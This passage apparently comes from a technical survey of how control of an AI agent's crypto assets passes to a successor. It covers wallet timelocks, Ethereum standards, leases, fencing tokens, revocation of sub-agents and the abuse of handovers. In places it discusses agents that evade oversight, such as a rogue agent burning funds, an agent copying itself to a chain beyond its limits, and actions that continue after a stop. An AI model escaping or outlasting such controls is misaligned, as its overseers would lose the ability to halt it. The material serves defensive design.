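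*Automatically Refresh Liana Inheritance Timelocks with Payjoin* describes a way to restart timelocks without a separate transaction. It cites a 2024 study in which people typically either spent their coins soon after receiving them or held them for long periods, so many coins need deliberate refreshing. In a payjoin, the recipient of a payment adds some of their own coins to the transaction. Those coins count as spent, which restarts their timelocks. This would be convenient for an agent that customers pay often, but if the wallet software does it automatically, the recovery key could stay locked long after the agent's main program had stopped responding.

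Besides the recovery key, the successor needs the wallet's *descriptor*, a line of text that records its keys and spending conditions. A thief who finds only the descriptor can see the balance and past transactions but cannot spend anything, so an owner who accepts that loss of privacy can safely give copies to several guardians.

### ERC-8181 and an account that owns itself

ERC-8181 builds on ERC-6551, an Ethereum standard that lets a smart-contract account belong permanently to a single NFT (a unique token). Whoever holds the token controls the account. ERC-8181 sends the token into the account it controls. Nobody outside then holds the token, so nobody can take over the agent by buying or stealing the token.

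Other parties can still sign for the account if its setup names them as *executors*. An executor may be a program in a TEE, a key that a network of computers holds jointly, or another contract. Ethernal lists six permissions, which the contract stores as the bits of a single number.

| Bit | Value | What the executor may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Call other contracts |
| 1 | 2 | Run another contract's code as if it were the account's own |
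| 2 | 4 | Record a fingerprint of the agent's memory or work |
| 3 | 8 | Add, change or remove executors |
| 4 | 16 | Transfer assets |
| 5 | 32 | Submit liveness proofs |

The contract adds the values of a key's permissions to get a single number. The example agent has to call the lending contract, move stablecoins and show that it is running, so its key would have the permission number 1 + 16 + 32 = 49. A separate program that only submitted liveness proofs would have 32, and anyone who stole its key could not spend anything. Bit 1 is dangerous because it lets borrowed code overwrite the account's records, possibly including the list of executors.

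The order of setup is critical:

1. Create the token and its account.
2. Name at least one executor and give it the permissions it needs.
3. Name a recovery nominee and set the timeout.
4. Send the token into its own account.

If the builder sends the token to the account before naming an executor, the account locks, and Ethernal warns that this cannot be undone. The account accepts commands only from the token's holder, which is now the account itself, and it cannot issue the first one. A careful builder would complete the four steps, have the executor send one dollar out of the account, and deposit the other $99,999 only after that payment went through.

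While the agent works, an executor with bit 5 submits the liveness proofs described earlier. The nominee can call triggerRecovery once

current time − time of last proof > timeout

Each proof is a transaction, so an agent that can no longer pay transaction fees will eventually become open to recovery too. In terms of the five states, the account goes straight from active to executable. The interface, as Ethernal describes it, has no challenge, no grace period and no function for cancelling a recovery. Cyan and Ruderman call their mechanism a "simple timeout + nominee model" and ask readers whether the standard should also specify recovery by several signers, guardians or a DAO.

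A builder can add a grace period without changing the standard, because the nominee can be a contract. For example, the contract could let three of the five guardians propose a recovery, then wait 24 hours before calling triggerRecovery. If the agent submits a new proof during those 24 hours, the call fails and the agent keeps control.

Ethernal presents triggerRecovery as the answer to a rogue agent that is burning its own tokens, but it would work only if the agent stopped submitting proofs, which it has no reason to do. Someone with bit 3 could remove the agent's permissions immediately. However, Ethernal points out that if a person ever had that permission, the claim that the agent owns itself is "conditional at best". The owner has to choose between an agent that nobody can overrule and one that somebody can stop quickly. With $100,000 of the owner's own money at stake, the ability to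 stop it seems clearly better.

The same permission allows an orderly handover while the agent still works. Antoine (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent?*, explains that the token cannot be transferred, so control can pass only by changing the executors. The account keeps its address, its reputation and its unfinished jobs. An owner who knows that a server will close on Friday could have a successor added on Thursday, without waiting for a timeout.

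Ethernal says that a recovery lets a person reassert control, but does not say whether the nominee receives the token or becomes an executor, or whether the old executors lose their permissions. If those permissions remain, a restarted agent could keep spending alongside its successor.

### Succession-Controlled NFTs and one transfer for many accounts

The draft standard for Succession-Controlled NFTs also uses token-bound accounts, but here a person or another account holds the token. One token can control several accounts, so the owner of the example agent could keep the loan in one and the free stablecoins in another, and let the agent sign for both.

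A contract called a registry determines when the token moves. The owner creates the token, deploys the registry, links the accounts and chooses a policy, which might depend on inactivity, guardians' approval or an outside data source. The registry needs only two functions. One reports whether succession is open, and the other carries out the succession and must fail if it is closed. The second function doesn't take a recipient as input, so the policy must determine beforehand who will receive the token.

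When the token moves, control of every linked account moves with it, so the successor does not have to find and claim each one. The loan stays in place because the account's address does not change. The successor does not gain control of assets in any account that the owner never linked.

Once the owner authorises a registry, only the registry can transfer the token. Ordinary transfers fail, even if the owner signs them, and the draft recommends disabling the approvals that would let others move the token. This stops a thief from bypassing the policy by sending the token elsewhere. It also stops the owner from selling or giving away the token while the registry is in force, although they can still spend from the linked accounts.

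The outcome also depends on whose missed check-ins the registry tracks. If the owner holds the token and has to check in once a month, the design covers an orphaned agent by passing the accounts to the successor after the owner disappears. It does nothing when the agent crashes, but the owner still has the token and can act directly. If the agent's own account holds the token, the registry can respond to a crash.

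The draft recommends a separate registry for each owner, since a shared one would give attackers a single valuable target. Its reference code creates the token, registry and first account in one transaction and sets the policy in another. If the owner died between the two, only the registry could move the token, and it would have no rule for doing so. The draft asks readers whether to combine the two steps.

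Participants in the discussion agreed to keep challenges and grace periods out of the standard and to document them separately as good practice. One compliant registry may therefore allow 30 days for an objection while another allows none, so anyone relying on a registry has to check its code. One participant also suggested that owners sign their succession instructions in advance, so that a registry could verify them later without constant check-ins. The draft's author liked the idea because the owner would have to act only to revoke an instruction.

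### ERC-7878 and the model of a will

Ethereum's *EIP-7878 Bequeathable tokens* follows the legal process for carrying out a will. In this standard an executor is a person who administers the will, unlike the signing keys that ERC-8181 calls executors. The process has four steps:

1. The owner calls setWill with a list of executors and a waiting period, the *moratorium*. A later call replaces the earlier will.
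2. After the owner's death, any one executor calls announceObit and names the inheritor. This publishes an *obituary* and starts the moratorium.
3. The owner or any executor can call cancelObit to stop the process. An executor can start it again later.
4. After the moratorium, an executor calls bequeath, and all the tokens go to the named inheritor.

The moratorium is a grace period, and the proposal recommends at least 30 days. The process relies on an executor's judgement that the owner has died, not on a liveness test, so it is more flexible than a timeout. A guardian acting as executor could start a transfer from an agent that had hung, run out of fee money or lost its owner, even if the agent was still sending heartbeats.

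The will does not name an inheritor, so the executor names one in the announcement. The contract requires no evidence of death. A single executor who is dishonest, or whose wallet a thief has taken over, can name any address, and the tokens will go there unless the owner or another executor notices in time. A single executor can also cancel every obituary. The proposal leaves such disputes to the courts, and the process is meant to restart after a ruling.

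For an agent with a loan, the biggest limitation is that a will covers only tokens in the agent's own balance, and only if their issuers have added the standard's functions to the token contracts. Even if the example agent's stablecoin supported the standard, the process would move the free $40,000 but leave behind the loan and the $60,000 of security held in the lending contract. The interface also doesn't freeze the tokens during the moratorium, so anyone with the old key could spend them before the inheritor received them.

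### Dead Man's Switch Cryptography and changing committees

*Dead Man's Switch Cryptography* (Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for a secret whose only keeper dies. Depending on the mode, the scheme either releases the secret only to nominees or provably destroys it. The secret could be the private key of an ordinary account, so this is the only one of the five designs that needs no special wallet or contract to hold the assets.

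A committee holds the secret in shares. Over many years, members leave, and a thief could collect enough shares, one at a time, to recover the secret. The scheme therefore passes the secret from one committee to the next without ever reassembling it.

The small example used earlier for Shamir's scheme shows how this can work. The key is 42, any three shares recover it, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. Guardians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 64, 3 and 53. Each guardian hides their own share in a new random curve:

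g₁(x) = 64 + 2x + x²
g₂(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x²
g₃(x) = 53 + x + 4x²

Each guardian then sends one point on their curve to each member of the new committee. New member 1 receives g₁(1) = 67, g₂(1) = 10 and g₃(1) = 58, and combines them with the same multipliers that recover the key:

3 × 67 − 3 × 10 + 58 = 229, which leaves 35 after division by 97

New members 2 and 3 get 30 and 27 in the same way. The three new shares are valid shares of the old key, because 3 × 35 − 3 × 30 + 27 = 42. Nobody sees the key during the handover. If the old guardians now erase their shares, a thief who stole two old shares and later steals two new ones still has too few from either committee to reconstruct the key.

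Banerjee and colleagues build on a more elaborate version of this idea called YOSO ("you only speak once"). Each committee member sends one round of messages and then has no further role. In earlier YOSO schemes, members stay anonymous until they have acted and erased their shares, so an attacker does not know in time whom to bribe or hack. One such scheme withstands an attacker who controls roughly a quarter of the participants at any moment.

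In release mode, the scheme encrypts the secret with the nominees' recorded public keys so that only they can read it. Zero-knowledge proofs let participants show that they followed the rules without revealing their shares. The encryption also commits each message to one key, so a dishonest participant cannot prepare a message that opens validly under two keys.

Release mode suits an agent that has only an ordinary account, but the successor should move the money to a new account at once, as with any restored key. Delete mode would destroy the last usable key to such an account and make the $100,000 permanently inaccessible. It makes more sense for private data in an agent's memory, or for a signing key that a smart-contract account has already replaced. In either mode, the committees need a reason to keep serving for years and a way to learn that the keeper has gone.

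### If the agent wakes up an hour late

Suppose the example agent crashes just after its noon heartbeat, owing $46,000 against $60,000 of security. The price of ether is rising and will take the debt to $48,000, the liquidation point, at 15:30. The guardians and the contract both use a three-hour timeout, which ends at 15:00. The agent restarts at 16:00.

Under ERC-8181, the result depends on how quickly the nominee acts. If the owner is the nominee and triggers recovery at 15:00, they have half an hour to add $10,000 to the loan. If they add it, the debt at 15:30 is about 69% of the security and the loan stays open. If the owner is asleep, nobody adds the money and outsiders close the loan. The agent then restarts, submits a new proof and keeps control of what is left.

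Under ERC-7878, a guardian announces an obituary at 15:00, which starts a 30-day moratorium. Nobody gains the power to add collateral to the loan during that time, so the loan is lost at 15:30 whatever the guardian does. But the agent can cancel the obituary when it restarts.

| | ERC-8181, owner acts at 15:00 | ERC-8181, owner is asleep | ERC-7878, guardian acts at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan at 15:30 | Safe | Liquidated, with $2,400 lost | Liquidated, with $2,400 lost |
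| Agent restarts at 16:00 | It has lost control and cannot cancel | It keeps control of $49,600 | It cancels and keeps control of $49,600 |
| Agent never restarts | The owner controls everything | The owner can take over on waking | The inheritor gets $40,000 after 30 days, and $9,600 stays in the lending contract |

ERC-8181 gives the better result here because the price was rising. If the price had been steady, the owner would have taken control from an agent that was about to recover, and would then have had to set the account up again. Under ERC-7878, the same four hours of downtime would have cost little more than the fees for an announcement and a cancellation.

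A builder could get most of both benefits by separating the urgent payment from the transfer of control. ERC-8181's six permissions do not limit amounts or destinations, so a guardian with permission to transfer assets could take everything. But an executor can be a contract, and one contract could give guardians only the limited power described earlier, to pay up to $10,000 into the loan after two missed heartbeats. A second contract, acting as the nominee, could require three guardians and a 24-hour wait before a full recovery. In the example, a guardian would add the money soon after 14:00, and the agent would restart at 16:00 with the loan safe and the agent still in control. This design needs more code, and a bug in that code could expose the whole account.

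### What people have tested and used

The published descriptions of these five designs report no case of a failed agent's funds reaching a successor outside a test. The closest recorded event is Agent-911's rescue of tokens on a test network. Unpublished handovers may have happened, but there is no record from which to estimate how often these mechanisms work.

| Design | Status | Reported tests and costs |
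|---|---|---|
| Liana | In use | Refreshing a coin costs a transaction fee, which payjoin can reduce |
| ERC-8181 | Draft, with a contract on the Base Sepolia test network | An agent has recorded its own state, but nobody has reported a recovery |
| Succession-Controlled NFTs | Draft, with a version on the Sepolia test network | 84 passing tests and about 100,000 gas to carry out a succession |
| ERC-7878 | Proposed standard with a reference contract | A set of tests, with no published costs |
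| Dead Man's Switch Cryptography | Preprint from July 2026 | Security proofs, with no implementation mentioned in the abstract |

Liana has the best evidence behind it, though as a tool for inheritance rather than for recovering assets from a failed agent. Prost lists it among the tools people can already use, and notes that another wallet, Nunchuk, launched a scheme with the same on-chain mechanism at the end of 2025. The Bitcoin network applies the timelock the same way whether the primary key belongs to a person or a program, but no one has tested whether an agent would reliably refresh its coins for years.

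Cyan and Ruderman submitted ERC-8181 to Ethereum's standards repository in March 2026, and a later proposal, *ERC-8269*, still lists it as a draft. Its main demonstration took place on 28 December 2025. An AI agent named Kieran, which shares its name with the proposal's first author, decided when to record a fingerprint of its memory and had the transaction signed without a person's involvement. According to Ethernal, the agent's key could only record fingerprints, not transfer assets or submit liveness proofs. The demonstration therefore did not test the parts of the design that matter for a handover.

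The draft for Succession-Controlled NFTs is the only one of the three Ethereum proposals with published costs. Creating a token, registry and account takes about 384,000 gas, and setting the policy takes about 27,000. At the price used earlier, 12 gwei per unit of gas, these steps cost roughly 0.0049 ether in total. Carrying out the succession costs the successor another 0.0012 ether. The number of linked accounts should make little difference to the cost, because only the token moves.

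At those prices, an owner can afford to rehearse with real money. They could put $10 in the account, set the timeout to one hour, switch the agent off and ask the successor to take over without help. Restarting the agent afterwards would show whether it could still spend.

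## Stopping the old agent after the handover

After taking control, a successor may find that the old agent is still running. *Split control* means that both can act on the same assets and neither takes account of the other. It often begins with a false trigger, when guardians replace an agent that was only paused or cut off. It can also follow a real crash if someone later restarts the machine.

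Suppose the example agent loses its network connection just after its noon heartbeat. At 15:00 the guardians add the owner as a signer on its smart-contract account but forget to remove the agent's key. The connection returns at 16:00, when the debt is $46,000 against $60,000 of security. The owner and the agent each add $10,000 to the security. The duplication does little harm, since the debt falls to 57.5% of the security and $20,000 remains free.

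The owner then exchanges the $20,000 for ether to repay part of the loan. The agent's rules require it to keep free funds in stablecoins, so it sells the ether before the repayment goes through. The repayment fails and the owner tries again. If each exchange costs 0.3%, every round costs about $120 and the debt never falls, even though either the owner or the agent could have managed the loan alone.

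### Leases that expire

Distributed systems have the same problem when two programs try to control one file. One remedy is a *lease*, a right that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed this method for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A crashed computer cannot renew its lease, so the others only have to wait for it to expire, which takes less time when leases are short.

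An agent's key can work the same way. The draft standard ERC-8199 already gives each agent key an end time. If every heartbeat extended the example agent's key by three hours, and the agent had been out of contact since noon, it would lose its power to sign at 15:00. The account would also have to refuse renewals after the handover, or the agent's next heartbeat would restore that power.

A lease protects an asset only if the check on it is reliable. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that obtains a lease, pauses, and then writes to a file after the lease has expired and another program has taken over. Some programs have paused for several minutes while clearing unused memory, and a fault at GitHub once delayed network messages by about 90 seconds. Checking the clock just before writing does not prevent this, because the pause can fall between the check and the write.

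Lease software can fail even when the clocks are right. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) tested a method by which several computers agree on who holds a lease. It used a model checker, a program that searches through possible sequences of events, and found a sequence of 35 states that ended with two owners, although every timer ran on time. In that sequence, the computers that vote on the lease crash independently of those competing for it, which may not be possible in a real two-machine system. The paper also found an arithmetic error that could activate an expired lease.

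A smart-contract account avoids the pause problem if its own code checks the end time when it executes a transaction. If the agent's control ends at 15:00, a payment it signs at 14:59 fails if it reaches the ledger at 15:01. But the account can protect only the assets it controls, so an exchange or a cloud host needs its own check.

### Fencing tokens and control epochs

Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time a new holder takes the lease. In his example, the first program receives the number 33 and pauses. A second program receives 34 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes and sends a write with 33, the storage server rejects it because it has already processed a 34. The server can do this without a clock and without determining whether the first program had crashed.

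The resource itself has to check the fencing token. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a check made by the scheduler before it sends out the work is too early to catch a late write. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that issues fencing tokens with its locks but does not check them on ordinary writes to storage, so a program that ignores the lock can still write.

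HearthNet, the smart-home prototype, does check whether an agent restarting after a crash is resending a command based on an old record of the home or reusing an expired lease. Zhan and colleagues tested each case five times, and the system rejected all ten attempts without refusing any valid command. They assumed that agents may crash but do not cheat.

A smart-contract account can use a *control epoch*, a counter that rises at every handover. Each signed instruction includes the epoch in which it is valid, and the account executes it only if

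signature is valid and epoch in the instruction = epoch in the account

Suppose the example agent works in epoch 7. The handover replaces its key with the owner's and raises the epoch counter to 8 in a single transaction. When the agent reconnects at 16:00 and signs a $10,000 payment for epoch 7, the account rejects it.

Removing the agent's key would also stop that payment. The counter adds protection against permissions that do not appear in the list of signers, such as those the agent signed for its sub-agents. Without it, every unsent instruction from before the handover could become valid again if the trigger turns out to be false and the owner reinstates the agent with the same key. The counter keeps those instructions invalid because the agent returns in epoch 9.

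*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses epochs to exclude outdated controllers, but never as evidence that an earlier action did not happen. An epoch does not show what the old agent has already done, so the owner should check the ledger before adding $10,000 to the loan. The agent's own payment may have gone through just before the handover. The ledger does not settle whether such a payment legally binds the owner.

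### Why a copied key cannot be fenced

An ordinary account cannot enforce an epoch, so every copy of its key keeps working. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, points out that revoking a key someone else holds requires a way to inform whoever verifies it. For an ordinary Ethereum account, the verifier is the whole network, which has no procedure for cancelling a key.

As after restoring a backup key, the successor therefore has to move the assets to a new account. If anyone can reach the old agent's machine, they should switch it off first, because even an honest agent can get in the way by spending the ether needed for fees. Suppose the example agent had an ordinary account and its debt had grown to $46,000, more than the $40,000 of free funds could repay at once. If the lending contract accepts repayments from any address, and ignoring fees, the successor could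 proceed as follows:

1. Send the free $40,000 to the new account.
2. Exchange it for ether there and repay $40,000 of the debt, leaving $6,000.
3. Withdraw $50,000 of the security to the new account. The remaining $10,000 keeps the debt at 60% of the security.
4. Repay the last $6,000 from the new account.
5. Withdraw the last $10,000.

The successor ends up with $54,000, the account's full value after its debt. The greatest danger is between steps 2 and 3, when the old key can withdraw the $50,000 or borrow against it again. A contract that combined the steps in one transaction could prevent this, if the lending contract allowed it. After the move, someone still has to watch the old address, because customers may keep sending money there.

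### What outlives a change of signer

Replacing the signer of a smart-contract account avoids such a move, but it leaves in place everything else attached to the old agent or its address.

| What remains | Why it survives | What the successor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed but unsent transactions | A signature has no end date unless the signer adds one | Raise the epoch, or on an ordinary account send another transaction with the same number |
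| Token spending approvals | The token's contract stores them under the account's address | Set each approval to zero |
| Exchange and cloud credentials | The company that issued them decides whether they work | Cancel each one with that company |
| Open positions | Loans belong to the address, and orders may belong to an exchange account | Take over or close each one |
| Sub-agents with delegated powers | Their credentials may work without the old agent | Cancel the credentials or wait for them to expire |

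Spending approvals are easy to miss. An approval lets another address withdraw a token up to a set limit, and trading programs often approve an exchange's contract for an unlimited amount to avoid paying a fee for each new approval. That contract can later take the tokens without a new signature from the account, so raising the control epoch does not stop it. If an attacker found a flaw in the contract, they could take the example agent's free $40,000 even after a perfect handover. The ledger records every approval, so the successor can find them all.

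No public record lists an agent's exchange and cloud credentials, so the owner needs to keep a list before anything fails. Okta, which sells identity software, describes an August 2025 attack involving Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records. Attackers used access tokens issued months earlier to get into the systems of more than 700 organisations. Although this was a theft rather than a failed handover, the tokens worked because nobody had cancelled them.

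### Work already under way

Stopping an agent does not always stop the actions it has started. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. None fully prevented further activity after a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. In some cases an action took effect after the framework had reported the stop. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through, and it blocked all the measured violations.

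Agents that give tasks to other agents are even harder to stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls available in November 2026. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, an operator can cancel tasks only one at a time, and the protocol does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. *Airlock* found no framework that placed a check at the point where an action takes effect.

Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that an agent's work can continue after the usual signs of a shutdown. In their example, an agent puts a job in a remote queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and confirms that its program has exited. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the job, and a remote worker can still act on the reservation. A trading agent could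 leave a scheduled sale at an exchange in the same way.

Their protocol ends an agent's authority in three steps:

1. A central record ends the agent's current epoch, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every service that can carry out the agent's actions sets up a fence, which rejects requests from the old epoch.
3. Each service accounts for the requests it accepted before its fence was up, and for messages still travelling to other services.

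The protocol has three possible results: the old agent's authority has ended, it is still active somewhere, or there is not enough evidence to tell. A lack of response from a service never counts as evidence that the authority has ended. So if an exchange offers no fence, expiry date or reliable status report, the evidence remains insufficient however long the successor waits. The protocol also does not reverse actions that a service accepted before its fence was in place.

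Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases on a local system. When they only cancelled the task, a late action went through in both trials. It also went through in the one trial where they ended the epoch without setting up a fence. When they did both, the system rejected the action in both trials, and did so again after a restart and when a second process tried to use outdated records. The tests involved no real exchange or other outside service, so they support the logic of the method but do not show that companies could or would adopt it.

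A sub-agent may also work for several agents at once, so cutting off every sub-agent the old agent used would interrupt the others' work. Zhu and Wang let a shared sub-agent continue only if it has enough authority from another source and switches to that source explicitly. *VERA* (2026) similarly revokes a single link in a chain of delegation and keeps any sub-agent that has another valid link.

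A revocation that is received may still not stop the old agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system of 16 servers with eight gateways, the programs that decide whether an agent's request goes through. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. When the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of 225 later requests took effect.

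The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the researchers rebuilt the system. The proportion reflects how they divided the requests between the two receivers, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. In another test, a live agent chose its own requests. After the revocation, its actions took effect 145 times when the connection was blocked and never when the connection worked. A successor who receives an exchange's confirmation should therefore try a harmless request with the old credential and check that it fails.

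### Sub-agents that need a parent's heartbeat

Revoking a sub-agent's access is particularly hard when services check its credentials without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) found no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of such credentials. It suggests limiting the number of actions each credential allows, which limits the harm a sub-agent can do before the revocation takes effect. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol, instead relies on credentials that expire, typically within minutes for short-lived sub-agents.

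Deochake's Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials makes a sub-agent's credential depend on its parent, the agent that created it. The parent signs a heartbeat at regular intervals and sends it to its sub-agents. To use a service, a sub-agent signs a random number from that service together with the latest heartbeat. The service checks both signatures and rejects a heartbeat that is too old. The check needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so it works even when the service cannot reach the parent.

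If the parent stops, its sub-agents can keep acting for a limited time W:

W ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With Deochake's recommended interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds plus any clock error. The longest period measured at these settings was 39.2 seconds. Deochake describes the 40-second limit as a 90-fold improvement over access tokens that last an hour. It is a 7.5-fold improvement over certificates that last five minutes.

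In one experiment, Deochake killed the parent of five sub-agents running on GPT-4o-mini. With one-hour tokens, the sub-agents made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before observation ended. At that rate, about four calls a second, the tokens would have allowed roughly 14,000 calls in total. With heartbeat-bound credentials and a 20-second limit, the sub-agents made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

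The limit depends on accurate clocks. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the period grows to 70 seconds. A thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can keep the sub-agents authorised until the services start rejecting that key. The limit also excludes the time someone takes to notice that a parent is misbehaving and shut it down.

If the old agent is still running after the handover, it keeps sending heartbeats, so its sub-agents keep their powers. To prevent this, the owner could act as the old agent's parent and stop sending it heartbeats. Deochake's design lets a parent exclude one child while the others continue, but this would cut off the old agent's sub-agents only if each service checked every level of the chain.

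Cutting off sub-agents quickly also carries a risk. Suppose a sub-agent's only job is to add collateral to the loan. If its parent crashed for two minutes during a sharp rise in the price of ether, the sub-agent would lose its authority just when the loan needed more collateral. The owner could allow a longer heartbeat age for that task, since a sub-agent that can only add collateral can do little damage.

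### Copies and restored backups

A replacement may be a new version of the old agent or a copy restored from a backup. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each successor receives a copy of the original agent's permission, they can spend 200 units between them without either exceeding its own limit.

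In one design, a ledger outside the agents records every version as a new generation and divides the remaining allowance among the successors. One indivisible step disables the old version and activates the new ones, so a crash cannot leave both able to spend. A version restored from a backup also counts as a new generation, even if its code is identical, and it does not recover any allowance that an earlier version spent.

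Suppose the example agent may spend $5,000 a day and keeps the running total in its own memory. It fails after spending $4,000, and the owner restores that morning's backup. The restored memory shows a total of zero, so the agent could spend another $5,000 that day. The account should therefore keep the total itself and carry it over to the new signer.

Zhu and Wang ran 32 test situations through each of two interfaces, and the prototype reached the expected decision in all 64 runs. It also passed tests that simulated crashes at 16 points. They then connected the prototype to two existing self-modifying agent systems, where it blocked the old version after each replacement. The guarantees hold only if every protected action passes through the prototype. It also does not verify who is calling it, which it would need to do before guarding real money.

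### Inherited limits in ERC-8370

*ERC-8370*, a proposed Ethereum standard, is meant to solve the sub-agent problem by attaching limits to an agent's identity. Each agent has a mandate that sets how much it may spend, whom it may pay and when its authority ends. Every clause in a child agent's mandate must be at least as strict as the same clause in its parent's. A generation counter, which can only decrease, limits how many further generations the agent can create.

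The proposal also includes a cascading freeze. The contract that approves an action checks the agent's whole line of ancestors, so when a guardian freezes one agent, all its descendants stop too. This suits split control better than heartbeats because it works while the old agent is still running. In the example, the guardians could freeze the agent at 15:00, and its sub-agents would lose their powers at once. The freeze would also stop any sub-agent protecting the loan, so the owner would have to be ready to take over that job.

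The author has deployed a working version on a test network, where the contract will not create a child with a higher spending cap than its parent's. A later addition blocks an action unless an approved reviewer has signed a favourable verdict on it. The author acknowledges that the tests are a weak trial of independent review, because the author created and approved the reviewer used in them.

The author also acknowledges other weaknesses in the proposal. An agent that can write its own code and pay its own running costs could copy itself to a blockchain where the rules do not apply. On any chain, recording an agent's spending does not prevent it unless the assets are held by a contract or custodian that enforces the limit. A thief with the guardian's key would have total control, so the author recommends requiring several keys, although the test version uses only one.

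Limits on individual children do not cap what they spend together. If a parent may spend €100 and creates ten children with the same limit, the children could spend a total of €1,000. The author suggests an optional shared budget, from which the parent gives each child a share. A child may stop before spending its whole share. The test contract lets a child return money only to its real parent and rejects a return that exceeds the correct amount by even the smallest unit. It remains undecided whether the standard should require such a rule.

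Under ERC-8226, a related proposal, a child agent has no authority until the principal approves it separately. The author first argued that an agent could escape the proposal's limits by creating a child, but corrected the text after another participant pointed out this rule. Separate approval is slower for an agent that needs many helpers at short notice, but it helps a successor, because each child's authority comes from a separate grant that the successor can look for and cancel.

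## Deliberate misuse of the transfer mechanism

A rule that transfers assets after an agent has been silent for a certain period gives the recipient a reason to cause or fake that silence. A grace period protects less well against deliberate outages than accidental ones, because an attacker can try to prolong the outage until the grace period ends.

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about key recovery in general. Helpers, backup devices and transactions signed in advance make an owner less likely to lose access for good, but each can also give someone new a way to take the assets. Of the 77 systems they reviewed, 22 include collusion in their descriptions of possible attackers, 20 include malicious participants and 8 include coercion. These counts reflect which threats the papers discuss, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. The coercion count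 is a lower bound because few papers model coercion formally.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, uses an escalator's emergency button to illustrate two opposite failures. Bystanders may not press it when someone is caught, or someone may press it without cause and injure the riders. A handover can fail in the same two ways, but a false handover can be lucrative, unlike a needless press of the button.

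The example agent's account is worth $60,000 after subtracting its $40,000 loan. Under the rules used earlier, a dishonest successor would have to keep the agent silent for 28 hours, through the timeout, the challenge and the grace period. If that costs $500 an hour, the attempt costs $14,000 and is profitable on average if its chance of success is above 23%. An outsider could also profit without any transfer of control. The agent's debt is in ether and its security is in stablecoins, so a rise in the price of ether brings the loan closer to liquidation. An outsider who stops the agent from adding security at such a time could earn the $2,400 liquidation reward.

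### Cutting off a healthy agent

A theft in April 2026 shows how an attacker can profit by disabling a working part of a system. KelpDAO's bridge moved a token called rsETH between blockchains. The bridge released tokens on Ethereum after a verifier run by LayerZero Labs signed a statement that a matching message existed on the other chain. The verifier read that chain through several servers.

According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), attackers tampered with the company's servers, which then returned false data to the verifier and correct data to the monitoring tools. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attackers used a denial-of-service attack to disable an outside provider's servers, which they had not compromised. The verifier automatically switched to the two servers that still responded, both of which were compromised. Sixty-five minutes later, the attackers unlocked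 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

The fallback worked like a badly designed handover because it relied on fewer sources when one stopped responding, although no agent lost control of a wallet here. A safer rule would require more agreement among the remaining sources. KelpDAO had reduced the number of verifiers it required from two to one. LayerZero Labs now refuses to act as the only required verifier for any application. The drawback of requiring two is that messages stop whenever either verifier fails.

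An agent can send its heartbeats by several independent routes so that an attacker has to block them all, though each extra route adds to the running costs. Checking whether other programs at the same host have also gone silent helps with ordinary outages, but it would not reveal an attack on a single agent.

A longer timeout also makes the attack more expensive. In the example, an extra hour costs the attacker $500. But it costs the owner an average of about $240 each time the agent really fails with its loan near liquidation, because the owner has a 10% risk of losing $2,400 during that hour.

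### False reports and groundless challenges

Watchdogs can deliberately send false reports, or an attacker can take over enough of them to outvote the rest. In the Agent-911 prototype, anyone who controlled two of the three watchdog keys could declare a healthy agent dead. Honest watchdogs can also be wrong if they depend on a compromised source, as LayerZero's verifier did.

The simplest defence is for a report to start a challenge period before any transfer, so that a healthy agent can answer it. However, Agent-911's 20-second rescue would then take at least as long as the challenge period, and a thief with the agent's key could rebut a true report.

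A guardian can also abuse challenges by sending enough of them to drain the agent's reserve. Suppose the agent must answer each challenge with its own transaction, which costs at least 0.000252 ether. A reserve of 0.05 ether then pays for at most 198 answers. A guardian who sent a challenge every ten minutes would exhaust it within 33 hours, at roughly the same cost to themselves. The agent would then miss the next challenge although nothing else was wrong with it. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues list this attack, *fee griefing*, among the ways to exploit a recovery system's incentives.

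The contract can prevent this by making the challenger pay for the answer in advance. It can also limit the number of weekly challenges, but the limit should apply to each guardian separately, because a dishonest guardian could use up a shared limit just before a real failure. If each of the five guardians can make one challenge a week, the agent faces at most five a week. A guardian who has already made a challenge that week must rely on the others if the agent then fails.

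### Guardians who collude

Under a 3-of-5 rule, three dishonest guardians could take the account and keep $20,000 each. Outsiders may also buy guardians' votes or threaten them.

IPTF recommends a guardian threshold high enough to withstand the collusion an owner expects. But a higher threshold makes honest recoveries fail more often, and it lets a smaller group hold out for payment. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two guardians can block a recovery.

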